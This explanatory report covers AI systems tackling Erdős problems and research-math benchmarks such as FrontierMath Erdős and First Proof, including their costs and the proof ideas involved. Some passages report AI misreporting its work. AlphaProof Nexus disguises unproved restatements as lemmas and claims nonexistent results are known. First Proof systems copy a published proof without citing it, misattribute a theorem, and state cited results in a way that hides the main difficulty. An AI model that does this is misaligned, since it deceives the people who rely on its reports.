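The proof handles smaller primes with a counting argument. If m is chosen at random between M and 2M for some large M, each of its lower base-p digits is large enough to force a carry with probability at least about 1/3, so doubling m usually gives a number of carries proportional to log M / log p. The number required is usually only about log k / log p, which is far smaller because k is about as large as log M. A particular m can fail if it has unusually few large digits or if one of the next k numbers is divisible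 by an unusually high power of p, but standard estimates show that both are rare. The total number of failures over all primes up to 2k is smaller than the number of candidates, so some m works for every prime at once.

These are all standard tools in number theory. In 2015 Carl Pomerance used Kummer's theorem and the near-randomness of digits to show that, for any fixed k, the single number m + k divides C(2m, m) for almost all m. The AI proof lets k grow with m and handles a more complicated divisor. When users of the website asked Pomerance about the AI proof, he replied on 11 January that his method should give a similar result, with a lemma identical to one in that proof. His note, *Remarks on the middle binomial coefficient*, carries this out and, according to Sothanaphan, allows k to grow much faster than log m, up to about e<sup>0.8√(log m)</sup>, for almost all m.

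### What "autonomous" and "new" meant

Tao described the solution as "more or less autonomously" produced by AI, after feedback on a first attempt. People chose the problem, decided what it meant, told the model that its first answer covered a different version, and passed the output from one system to the other. Some users briefly believed that people had also supplied mathematics, because the second proof seemed to rest on an observation someone had made in the discussion, but Barreto explained that GPT-5.2 Pro had not received it. Tao vouched for the result's autonomy, and the others accepted it. "Autonomous" therefore meant that no person had contributed a mathematical idea to the proof, although people had helped in other ways. Telling a model which question to answer can save it a good deal of work, especially when the original question is badly posed.

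A user called KoishiChan, who had often found old papers that solved problems credited to AI, then searched for an earlier solution to 728 and found none. Sothanaphan therefore records only that nobody has found an earlier solution, and allows that one may exist. Tao also pointed out that the website's users had only recently repaired the question, so mathematicians had had little opportunity to solve the repaired version. Given this and Pomerance's quick reply, the problem's open status is weak evidence that it was difficult.

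The proof of problem 728 was the first of its kind that the website's community recognised, but perhaps not the first that an AI system produced. In late January 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its agent Aletheia had autonomously solved four Erdős problems, and Zhang and colleagues date those solutions to December 2025.

### The register of AI contributions

As claims multiplied, Tao started a public wiki that records what AI has contributed to each Erdős problem. One category is for standalone AI solutions with no known equivalent in the literature, such as the solution to 728. *From Solvers to Research* gives these counts for the other main categories on 30 June 2026:

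| Contribution | Entries |
|---|---|
| AI solution, with a comparable one in the literature | 24 |
| AI solution that builds on the literature | 37 |
| Collaboration between people and AI | 116 |
| Literature search | 77 |
| Formalization | 184 |

A problem can have several entries, because one system may find a proof and another formalize it. Formalization alone has slightly more entries than the first three rows together, so many of the theorems were probably already known and AI only put them into Lean. Collaboration has overtaken literature search, which accounted for most of the changes to the website in the months after October 2025. This is to be expected, because each forgotten paper can be found only once.

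The amount of human thought in a "collaboration" with AI varies widely. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and is one of the website's most active contributors, told Quanta Magazine that AI deserved most of the credit for many of his recent papers: "The ideas involved were ideas I did not come up with myself." His part is to understand, simplify and generalise a model's idea.

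Entries can also change category. Soon after 728, Neel Somani obtained a proof of problem 281 from GPT-5.2 Pro. Readers tracing the references then found that the result follows from a 1936 paper by Davenport and Erdős together with a theorem of Rogers. The problem moved out of the standalone category, although the AI proof was quite different from the earlier one.

The register is a poor guide to how often AI fails, because people seldom publish failed attempts. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a separate database to record them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that it showed success rates of only 1 to 2%, with the successes mostly on easier problems. Google DeepMind's success rate in December was also low. Zhang and colleagues cite its finding that only 13 of 200 graded solutions (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct".

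### Autonomy and difficulty

In mid-January 2026, Tao observed that the more of a solution AI had supplied, the easier or less original the solution tended to be. Fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique. Modifications of existing proofs, such as turning a partial solution into a full one, came next. Harder and more original results came from long exchanges in which AI supplied a key calculation or step. For the most difficult papers, people did nearly all the mathematics and used AI for code, references or pictures.

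Problem 728 fits the easy end well. So do problems 729 and 401, which AI solved on 10 and 11 January and which needed only small changes to the same proof.

Some of this pattern would appear however good the models were. People can run a model on hundreds of problems with little effort, and it will usually solve alone the ones that are easiest for it. They then work on the problems that are left. The pattern therefore doesn't show how difficult a problem AI will eventually solve alone. The Decoder reported that Tao thought even moderately difficult Erdős problems might remain out of reach. Three months later, a model solved one of them from a single prompt.

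### Problem 1196

Problem 1196 is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The numbers from 50 to 99 form such a set, because even twice the smallest is 100. In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if A is a primitive set whose members are all at least x, then

∑ 1/(a log a) ≤ 1 + o(1),

where the sum runs over all a in A, and o(1) stands for an error that shrinks to 0 as x grows. For the numbers from 50 to 99, the sum is only about 0.16. Other primitive sets come arbitrarily close to 1, so the bound cannot be lowered. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford who had proved a related conjecture about primitive sets, had obtained a weaker bound.

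On 13 April 2026 Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, with a request for a complete proof or disproof and a warning that it might need "non-trivial, creative and novel elements". Readers reproduced the prompt in the thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. The model worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, writing the solution up as a paper took another 30 minutes.

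The main idea is a random walk that moves from a number to one of its divisors. At each step, the walk divides the current number n by a power q of some prime p, with probability log p / log n. From 12 it can divide by 2, 4 or 3, with probabilities of about 28%, 28% and 44%. These add up to 100% because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12, and the corresponding sum equals log n for every n. Number theorists write this log p as Λ(q), the von Mangoldt function, which is 0 when q is not a prime power.

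Suppose the walk starts from enormous numbers and reaches any number n with probability about 1/(n log n). This is consistent with the rule for each step, because the walk can reach n only from some multiple nq, and a classical estimate by Mertens gives

∑ 1/(nq log nq) × Λ(q)/log nq ≈ 1/(n log n),

where the sum runs over all q greater than 1. Every number the walk visits divides all the earlier ones, so it can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of reaching the different members therefore add up to at most 1. Since those probabilities are about 1/(a log a), the conjecture follows once the small errors are under control.

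Erdős's 1935 argument used only the largest prime factor of each number, and Lichtman's also used the second largest. In the comments on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, Lichtman recalled a plan to extend this to the k largest, which led to a k-dimensional optimization problem that looked too complicated. The new walk uses all the prime factors at once. Tao told Scientific American, in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, that everyone who had worked on the problem had begun with the same standard moves.

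Lichtman called the model's written proof "quite poor", and it took experts to find the idea in it. In May, Alexeev, Barreto and six colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, published a clearer account in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026). They also used the method to prove another conjecture from 1966, problem 1217, and a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had considered a master theorem for the subject. The method also gave a short proof of the conjecture that Lichtman had already proved. They believe the literature had overlooked it since 1935. This goes well beyond problem 728, where the person whose technique the proof resembled could obtain a similar result within days.

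Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that mathematicians saw "glimpses of original 'thought'" in results like this one. Tao considered the connection the result revealed a real contribution to the study of how whole numbers factorise, but said its long-term significance was still uncertain.

### Was it luck?

Tao wanted to know how the model had arrived at the von Mangoldt walk, but the published summary of its reasoning never mentioned the von Mangoldt function. It showed the model trying random chains of divisors early on, dropping them, looking for counterexamples and then returning to the chains. Other users later had GPT-5.4 question the original conversation, but this did not recover the missing step either. Tao suggested that there might be no coherent strategy to find, because with thousands of attempts at Erdős problems and only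 the successes reported, a lucky run could look like insight.

He proposed running the model on 1196 again without internet access and reporting every result. Arb Research, a research consultancy, sent him ten runs. Tao read them quickly and counted eight that claimed a proof. Seven of these took between 37 and 63 minutes by one commenter's list, and the eighth took 67. Almost all ten used a random chain of divisors. None emphasised the von Mangoldt walk, but several reached a sharper inequality than the original proof. Nobody appears to have checked all eight proofs in full, although their similarity makes it unlikely that most were wrong.

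A success rate of around 80% on this problem, compared with 1 or 2% across the whole list, makes luck a poor explanation and suggests that 1196 was easy for GPT-5.4 Pro, even though experts had failed to solve it. Tao concluded that there were several natural routes to a proof and that mathematicians had concentrated on a less suitable one. His January observation may therefore still hold if "difficulty" means difficulty for the model, but after about three months it was no longer a good guide to which human problems AI could solve alone.

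Later results differed even more from the January pattern. In May, a Google DeepMind agent solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, and an OpenAI model disproved the much better-known unit distance conjecture. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives Bloom's rough estimate that by August AI had solved three to five Erdős problems comparable to the 68 deep and important ones he selected for a new benchmark.

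Claims of AI-assisted progress had also spread beyond Erdős's list. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects 50 such reports on open problems, only 14 of them about Erdős problems. One of the others credits an automatic research agent with proving Michel Talagrand's 1989 conjecture in probability theory. A language model classified the outcomes based on the manuscripts' own claims, so the collection is better evidence of what people were attempting than of how many problems AI had solved.

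## Tests on fixed lists of research problems

The proof of problem 1196 showed that a language model could settle a question that specialists had failed to settle, but one success does not show how often this happens or how much computing goes into failed attempts. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that most of the public evidence about AI in research mathematics had not come from controlled experiments. People announce their successes but not their failures. They often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much human guidance the system had, and how close earlier papers had come to the answer. Tao added that people sometimes confuse the question of whether AI can do research mathematics with the question of whether people want it to.

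Adamczewski and Bloom describe the announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". They also point out that nobody had systematically run different models on the same problems, so it was hard to tell when AI first became able to solve them or which model was best.

A test on a fixed list fills most of these gaps. Somebody chooses the problems beforehand, runs a system on all of them and reports every outcome. Four projects did this in 2026, and their success rates ranged from zero to 60%. The rates differ mostly because the projects chose different problems and defined success differently.

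### Aletheia and 700 open problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Feng and colleagues did not have enough mathematicians to read 700 answers, so they relied on Aletheia's own verifier to choose which ones to read. The verifier assesses whether an answer written in ordinary mathematical prose is correct.

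| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 |

The readers could not mark the other 12 answers, in some cases because the question was too open-ended. Most of the first readers were not specialists in the relevant areas, and they worked quickly, at the risk of some wrong judgements. They left 27 answers for a smaller group of specialists, who consulted outside experts when they were unsure whether a correct answer was new.

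Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved the wrong problem. Nobody had told Aletheia which definitions the website uses, so it often used a different standard meaning of a term. For example, "convolution" can mean combining pairs of numbers with a given sum or with a given product. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left something out, which made the question too easy. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a fairly difficult question as Erdős had printed it, and outside experts then noticed that the wording did not express what he had meant to ask.

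The 13 remaining answers are 6.5% of the 200 that people graded and 1.9% of the 700 problems. *From Solvers to Research* explains that the 1.9% figure is not a rate of successful proofs. Most of the 13 answers cited or repeated published solutions. Aletheia's verifier may also have rejected some correct proofs among the 488 answers it did not pass on.

Feng and colleagues divided the 13 into five new solutions and eight that were already in the literature. Later accounts, including those of Liu and Zhang and colleagues, count four new solutions, which leaves nine in the literature. Most likely, one more problem changed category after January. Feng and colleagues had warned that their division was at best an upper bound on novelty and that readers might find more old solutions, as had already happened with problems 1026, 333 and 281.

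Even the count of five is generous. Three of the five solutions settle only one part of a problem with several parts, and the solution to problem 652 follows immediately from published results. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. They thought most highly of the solution to problem 1051, which asks whether the sum

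1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

must be irrational when the whole numbers aₙ grow fast enough. Aletheia and several mathematicians later generalised the answer and turned it into a paper.

Tao had advised the team to report the failures prominently. Feng and colleagues argue that claims about AI speeding up science usually describe only the tasks that went well and leave out the time people spend reading wrong answers, tracking down subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions. In this test, people read 212 answers to obtain four or five new results, or 42 to 53 answers per result. The study does not give the hours this took or the computing cost.

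### AlphaProof Nexus and 353 formal statements

When a system writes its proofs in Lean, the software rejects the wrong ones, so nobody needs to read them. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested this approach with AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system. The user gives it a Lean file containing a theorem statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro then edit the file. After each change, Lean tries to compile it, and the model uses the error messages to correct it. If a copy runs out of time with gaps left in the proof, it writes a comment on what it has learned, and the next round starts from there.

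The full version of the system also has AlphaProof, which tries to prove or refute individual gaps, and an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's. The search has to rank unfinished proofs, but Lean can only accept or reject finished ones. A cheaper language model therefore compares the unfinished proofs with one another, and the system converts the results into ratings like those used for chess players. The search devotes more effort to highly rated proofs.

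In May 2026 Tsoukalas and colleagues reported testing a system on all 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems then in Google DeepMind's public collection. The system stopped working on a statement if it had not resolved it after 3,000 rounds. It proved or disproved nine statements (2.5%).

One of the nine, problem 125, had been open since 1996. Let A be the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and let B be the numbers that use only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B always make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, for every large N. The answer is no, and the reason starts with powers of 3 and 4 that lie close together, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is

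81 + 27 + 9 + 3 + 1 = 121,

and the largest member of B below 256 is

64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85.

They add up to 206. Any larger sum must use a member of A of at least 243 or a member of B of at least 256, so no number from 207 to 242 is such a sum. Such gaps appear whenever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. The proof combines gaps at many sizes to show that the share can become arbitrarily small.

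The system also exposed faults in the formal statements. For problem 125 and part of problem 741, its first proofs relied on an unintended meaning of "density" (the share of the whole numbers that a set takes up). After people corrected the statements, it solved those versions too.

Tsoukalas and colleagues found two common patterns in a sample of the failures. Often the system moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and explicit instructions not to do this had no effect. It also left lemmas unproved, commenting that they were known results when no such results existed. A reader might have accepted either in a prose proof, but Lean rejects proofs with gaps.

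#### How many problems were settled

The nine solved statements, out of 353, belong to only seven numbered problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants. In Adamczewski and Bloom's reading, the system unambiguously resolved problems 26, 125, 152 and 846. Bloom's website also marks 741 as solved, but that depends on the meaning of density. The system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density remains open. Problems 12 and 138 are also still open, because the system settled only two of the three parts of 12 and proved only a variant of 138. The system therefore solved four or five whole problems, depending on whether 741 counts.

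#### What the successes cost

Each of the nine solutions cost a few hundred dollars in computing. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that this excludes the search through all 353 statements, which they call "a significant computational investment" without giving a total. If each of the 344 failed searches had cost $300, they would have added about $103,000, or more than $11,000 per statement solved. The real figure may well be higher, because unsuccessful searches ran to the limit of 3,000 rounds.

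*h1* (2026) later compared a newer system with AlphaProof Nexus on six of these statements, again averaging costs over successes only. The newer system ran into Lean's time limits on every attempt at problem 125. These failures lower its success rate, but the money spent on them is not included in its average cost.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested a basic version of their system, without AlphaProof or the evolutionary search, on the nine statements, and it solved them all. It cost two to five times as much as the full version on problems 125 and 138, the harder ones, but roughly half as much on most of the others. Because the comparison covered only statements that the full version had already solved, it could not identify any that only the basic version can solve. AlphaProof alone and versions with smaller language models solved none, so the strength of the main language model probably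 mattered more than the rest of the system.

A second list supports that conclusion. Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini translate 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on sequences of whole numbers, into Lean. To guard against mistranslation, their specialised system first had to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence. It then proved 44 of the conjectures, or 9%, at an average of about $10 each. Three months later, in August 2026, *OEIS Open* (2026) reported higher scores on the same 492 conjectures for general-purpose models in a simple agent, with a budget of up to $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. On a subset of 100 conjectures, with $200 for each, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44%.

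### FrontierMath Erdős

Most of the lists so far contained whatever problems someone had happened to collect. Bloom selected the problems for FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI published on 1 September 2026, by picking those he considered the most difficult and interesting of the 652 then open on his website. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom had previously criticised the use of his website as a benchmark because its problems vary so much in difficulty.

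The benchmark has 68 conjectures from 65 numbered problems. Google DeepMind's collection already had formal statements for 50 of them. AI translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed the translations. A system can succeed by proving either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It works in a sealed environment with Lean, a computer algebra system and the source text of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access. Only the text of its proof leaves that environment, and the Comparator tool checks it in a second sealed environment. The checker has a clean copy of Mathlib, so a model would gain nothing by tampering with its own copy.

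Epoch AI tested five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). The other four models, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, solved none.

The two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. The $218 solution was to problem 74, which concerns infinite networks that are almost bipartite. A network is bipartite if you can colour its points with two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. In the networks in problem 74, any n points can be made bipartite by deleting a few of the links between them, and the number of deletions allowed grows very slowly with n. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours to keep linked points different, however slow the growth. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours are enough if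 the growth is slow enough.

OpenAI had not published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch AI metered its use at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and removed one solution, to problem 1, because it had cost $405. The correction leaves a small bias against the model, which had paced its work based on the understated costs.

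#### More money and more attempts

Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. These do not count towards the benchmark score, but they show how much luck affects it.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
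| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

For 56 of the other 63 conjectures, Epoch AI completed two to five attempts each, 172 in total, and none succeeded. GPT-6 Astra solved the two problems that count towards the score every time, so those successes were not luck. It solved three other problems sometimes and the rest not at all within the budgets tried.

Problem 1 is historically the most important of the five. It dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} is an example, since its 16 selections give the 16 totals from 0 to 15. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with n members is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best construction known before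 2026, the largest member was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that this fraction can be made as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false.

If each failed attempt cost the full $300 limit, the benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each of the two solutions. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom consider $10,000 modest for an important open problem, which is reasonable given that mathematicians had worked on most of these problems for decades.

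#### What the score leaves out

A model that finds a correct argument but cannot put it into Lean gets no credit. Formalization can be very hard when the argument relies on theorems that Mathlib lacks. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 took 18 pages of prose, but its Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a deep result that nobody had formalized. A $300 budget would hardly cover work on that scale. Since the score leaves out correct arguments that were not formalized, 3% is a lower limit on how often GPT-6 Astra found a solution.

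The benchmark also gives no credit for partial progress. Mathematicians would value a proof that one of the conjectures implies a famous unsolved problem, since it would explain why nobody had settled the conjecture, but the checker cannot accept such a proof. The choice of subjects is narrow. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of members have the same sum, and Bloom acknowledges that the list reflects his own interests as well as Erdős's.

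Using open problems largely prevents a model from copying the answer. A problem may still have a forgotten solution, but this is much less likely than for the obscure problems on Bloom's website, because many specialists have studied the benchmark's problems. The protection will weaken as solutions are published and enter the training data of new models. Epoch AI's benchmark page now separately lists solutions from the official runs, Epoch AI's other attempts and outsiders. At the end of October 2026, every model Epoch AI had tested had a published training cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before any of the solutions existed.

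### First Proof

First Proof uses results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, rather than open problems. Every problem therefore has a solution, someone knows roughly how hard it was to find, and a model cannot have read the proof unless it leaked.

#### The first round

On 5 February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten research problems and gave everyone about a week to try them. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that in the organisers' own trials AI confidently presented a proof for every problem, but only two were correct. For one of those two, problem 9, a nearly identical proof was already in print.

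Companies reported better results with non-public systems. OpenAI initially thought six of its ten answers were probably right. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, lowered this to at least five after readers found the proof of problem 2 was wrong. According to Liu, a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's answers.

OpenAI's result is hard to compare with other results. Its model was still in training that week and solved more of the problems as it improved. OpenAI's staff suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented on them, and sometimes chose the best of several attempts. The rules barred mathematical help from people, but the organisers could not enforce this. They also had no formal grading, only an online discussion. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some submitted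 proofs were almost impossible to check.

#### The second round

For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves between 28 May and 1 June. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a system had to use publicly available models, release its own code, and answer all ten problems within 24 hours without further input. Besides OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem, the organisers accepted three university systems that call public models many times and combine or check their answers.

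The problems came from ten areas of mathematics, and each had a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers screened them by giving them to several models for up to 30 minutes each. They dropped two candidates, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and one because a search found a reference that nearly settled it. The models solved none of the remaining ten problems. The list is therefore harder for AI than a random sample of short research results.

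Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to grade the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without anyone needing to check the repair. A correct answer passed even if it was badly written or lacked citations.

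| System | Passed | Computing cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's answer passed. ProofCouncil produced no answer to problem 6 because of server errors at OpenAI, and the organisers think it would probably have passed otherwise. This is presumably why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with "six or seven". Technical faults also disrupted Momus's run, so its score of one pass is a poor measure of its design.

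ProofCouncil and the UCLA system both relied mainly on the model behind ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The UCLA system gave passing answers to the same five problems as ChatGPT alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil gave passing answers to two problems that ChatGPT failed, and cost about $3,000 more over the whole list. One of the two was a uniqueness question about a randomly disturbed heat equation, and all three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless. The people who set the problem had needed four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil used a different argument from theirs and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

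#### What the referees found

The referees' verdicts identify problems with attribution, which a Lean check would not detect. Problem 2, about when a strip of triangles can close up into a Möbius band, resembles a theorem that Richard Schwartz published in 2025. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, in places line by line and with his labels for the points. Two of them did not cite his paper, and the organisers write that a person who submitted such a solution would have faced a plagiarism complaint. Referees found missing or wrong citations in at least eight of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers.

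Some wrong answers would have misled a reader from outside the field. On a geometry problem set by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such theorem. On a problem about the heat equation, it claimed that a cited result holds everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, and this concealed the main difficulty. The referees repeatedly noticed that the systems explained routine steps in great detail and the hardest steps only briefly.

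The only problem that all four systems passed was to determine whether a certain geometric object, built from cells, can always be shrunk to a point. The answer is no, and a single counterexample proves it. The mathematicians who set the problem had spent two to three hours trying to prove that the object can always be shrunk before they looked for a counterexample, which they found immediately.

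A partial solution can pass. Problem 3 is to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality about weighted random sums holds. The mathematicians who set it had proved the inequality only for p up to 10<sup>−46</sup>, and a full answer may be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil missed their main idea but proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a second family of values that appears to be new. All three referees passed its answer with minor revisions.

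Expert referees can also disagree. On problem 8 they debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's answer or ask for major revisions, because it relied on a claim that they believed but could not quickly prove. They rejected it. Neither verdict would have been a pass, but the test has only ten problems, so how referees settled a similar disagreement between minor and major revisions would change a system's score by ten percentage points. The test is also limited to results with short proofs and to questions that a mathematician has already found worth asking. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can come up with good conjectures or definitions.

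### Computing cost and human hours

The four tests give very different prices for a confirmed result.

| Test | Confirmed | Computing cost per confirmed result | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | 13 of 700 problems, 4 or 5 of them new | Not reported | People read 212 answers |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9 of 353 statements | A few hundred dollars, without the failures | Experts compared the solved statements with the original questions |
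| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 conjectures | About $10,000, with the failures | Bloom chose or reviewed the statements beforehand |
| First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 problems | $23, with the failures | Two or three referees read each answer |

The gap between $23 and $10,000 exists mostly because the FrontierMath problems are harder. The First Proof problems had taken their contributors from a few hours to several months to solve, while specialists had failed for decades to solve many of the FrontierMath problems. FrontierMath also requires proofs to be written in Lean, which adds to the cost, but nobody has measured by how much.

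Only First Proof allows even a rough estimate of human hours. If each of the 30 referees worked two eight-hour days, they spent 480 hours in total, or about 12 hours for each of the 39 answers and 28 for each of the 17 that passed. At $50 an hour, refereeing one answer would cost about $600, roughly fifty times the cost of producing it with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The estimate leaves out the time of the editors, who turned the reports into verdicts, and of the referees who had checked the human solutions beforehand.

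With Lean, people do most of the checking before the run, and wrong proofs take up none of their time. Bloom had to approve the 68 statements only once, however many models Epoch AI tests. People still have to work out how to understand a proof after Lean accepts it. Bloom has written informal explanations of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions for his website, and he and Adamczewski describe the explanations as placeholders until experts prepare proper papers.

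## Counterexamples to the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures

In 2026, AI systems refuted two conjectures that were far better known than most of the problems on the fixed lists. OpenAI's May counterexample to the unit distance conjecture is an infinite family of point sets, and checking it required knowledge of algebraic number theory. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which an Anthropic mathematician found with Claude in July, consists of three polynomials, and anyone who can differentiate can check it by hand.

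### Points at distance 1

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. Points spaced 1 unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because most points have one neighbour to the right and one above.

A grid has more pairs of points at some longer distances than at distance 1. In a large square grid of n points with whole-number coordinates, two points are √65 apart if their coordinates differ by 1 and 8 or by 4 and 7, since 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65. Allowing for signs and order, each point far enough from the edges has 16 partners at this distance, so there are about 8n pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into 1. Multiplying 65, which is 5 × 13, by another suitable prime doubles the number of partners. At distance √1105, where 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, each point far enough from the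 edges has 32.

Longer distances need larger grids, which limits the gain. The best choice gives about n<sup>1 + c/log log n</sup> pairs, for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to 0 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has at most n<sup>1 + o(1)</sup> pairs, where o(1) also shrinks to 0 as n grows. The best proved upper limit, n<sup>4/3</sup>, dates from 1984. Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

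On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found sets of n points with at least n<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs at unit distance, for infinitely many n and a fixed δ > 0. OpenAI had been testing the model, a general-purpose reasoning model, on a collection of Erdős problems. The announcement does not give the number of problems in the collection.

The unit distance conjecture concerns only how the number of unit distances grows as the number of points n increases, so no single arrangement could refute it. The counterexample had to be an infinite family of arrangements, together with a proof that the number of unit distances grows fast enough.

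### From the grid to larger number systems

The construction starts by treating the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some primes have factors among these numbers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair and multiplying gives, for example,

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i.

Both results are at distance √65 from 0. With t primes there are 2<sup>t</sup> ways to choose the factors, so each new prime doubles the number of partners.

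A prime can split into more factors in a larger number system. For example, the numbers a + bi + c√3 + di√3 form a system of degree 4, because each is built from four whole numbers. In a system of degree D, a suitable prime splits into D factors, or D/2 pairs, so with t primes there are 2<sup>Dt/2</sup> ways to choose one factor from each pair.

These numbers are also points in the plane, but they crowd together. For instance, 7 − 4√3 is about 0.07, and its powers get arbitrarily close to 0. To get a finite set, the construction keeps only numbers that stay small when √3 is replaced by −√3. This replacement turns 7 − 4√3 into 7 + 4√3, which is about 13.9. Geometrically, the construction takes the part of a D-dimensional grid that lies inside a bounded region and projects it onto the plane.

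In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Tao gives a rough calculation of the result. If the t primes are all about as large as T, the set has about n = T<sup>Dt/2</sup> points, and each has about 2<sup>Dt/2</sup> partners. The number of pairs is then roughly

n × 2<sup>Dt/2</sup> = n<sup>1 + log 2/log T</sup>.

Erdős kept D at 2 and used more primes as n grew, which increased T and lowered the exponent towards 1. The exponent stays constant in the construction by OpenAI's model, which kept the primes fixed and let D grow instead.

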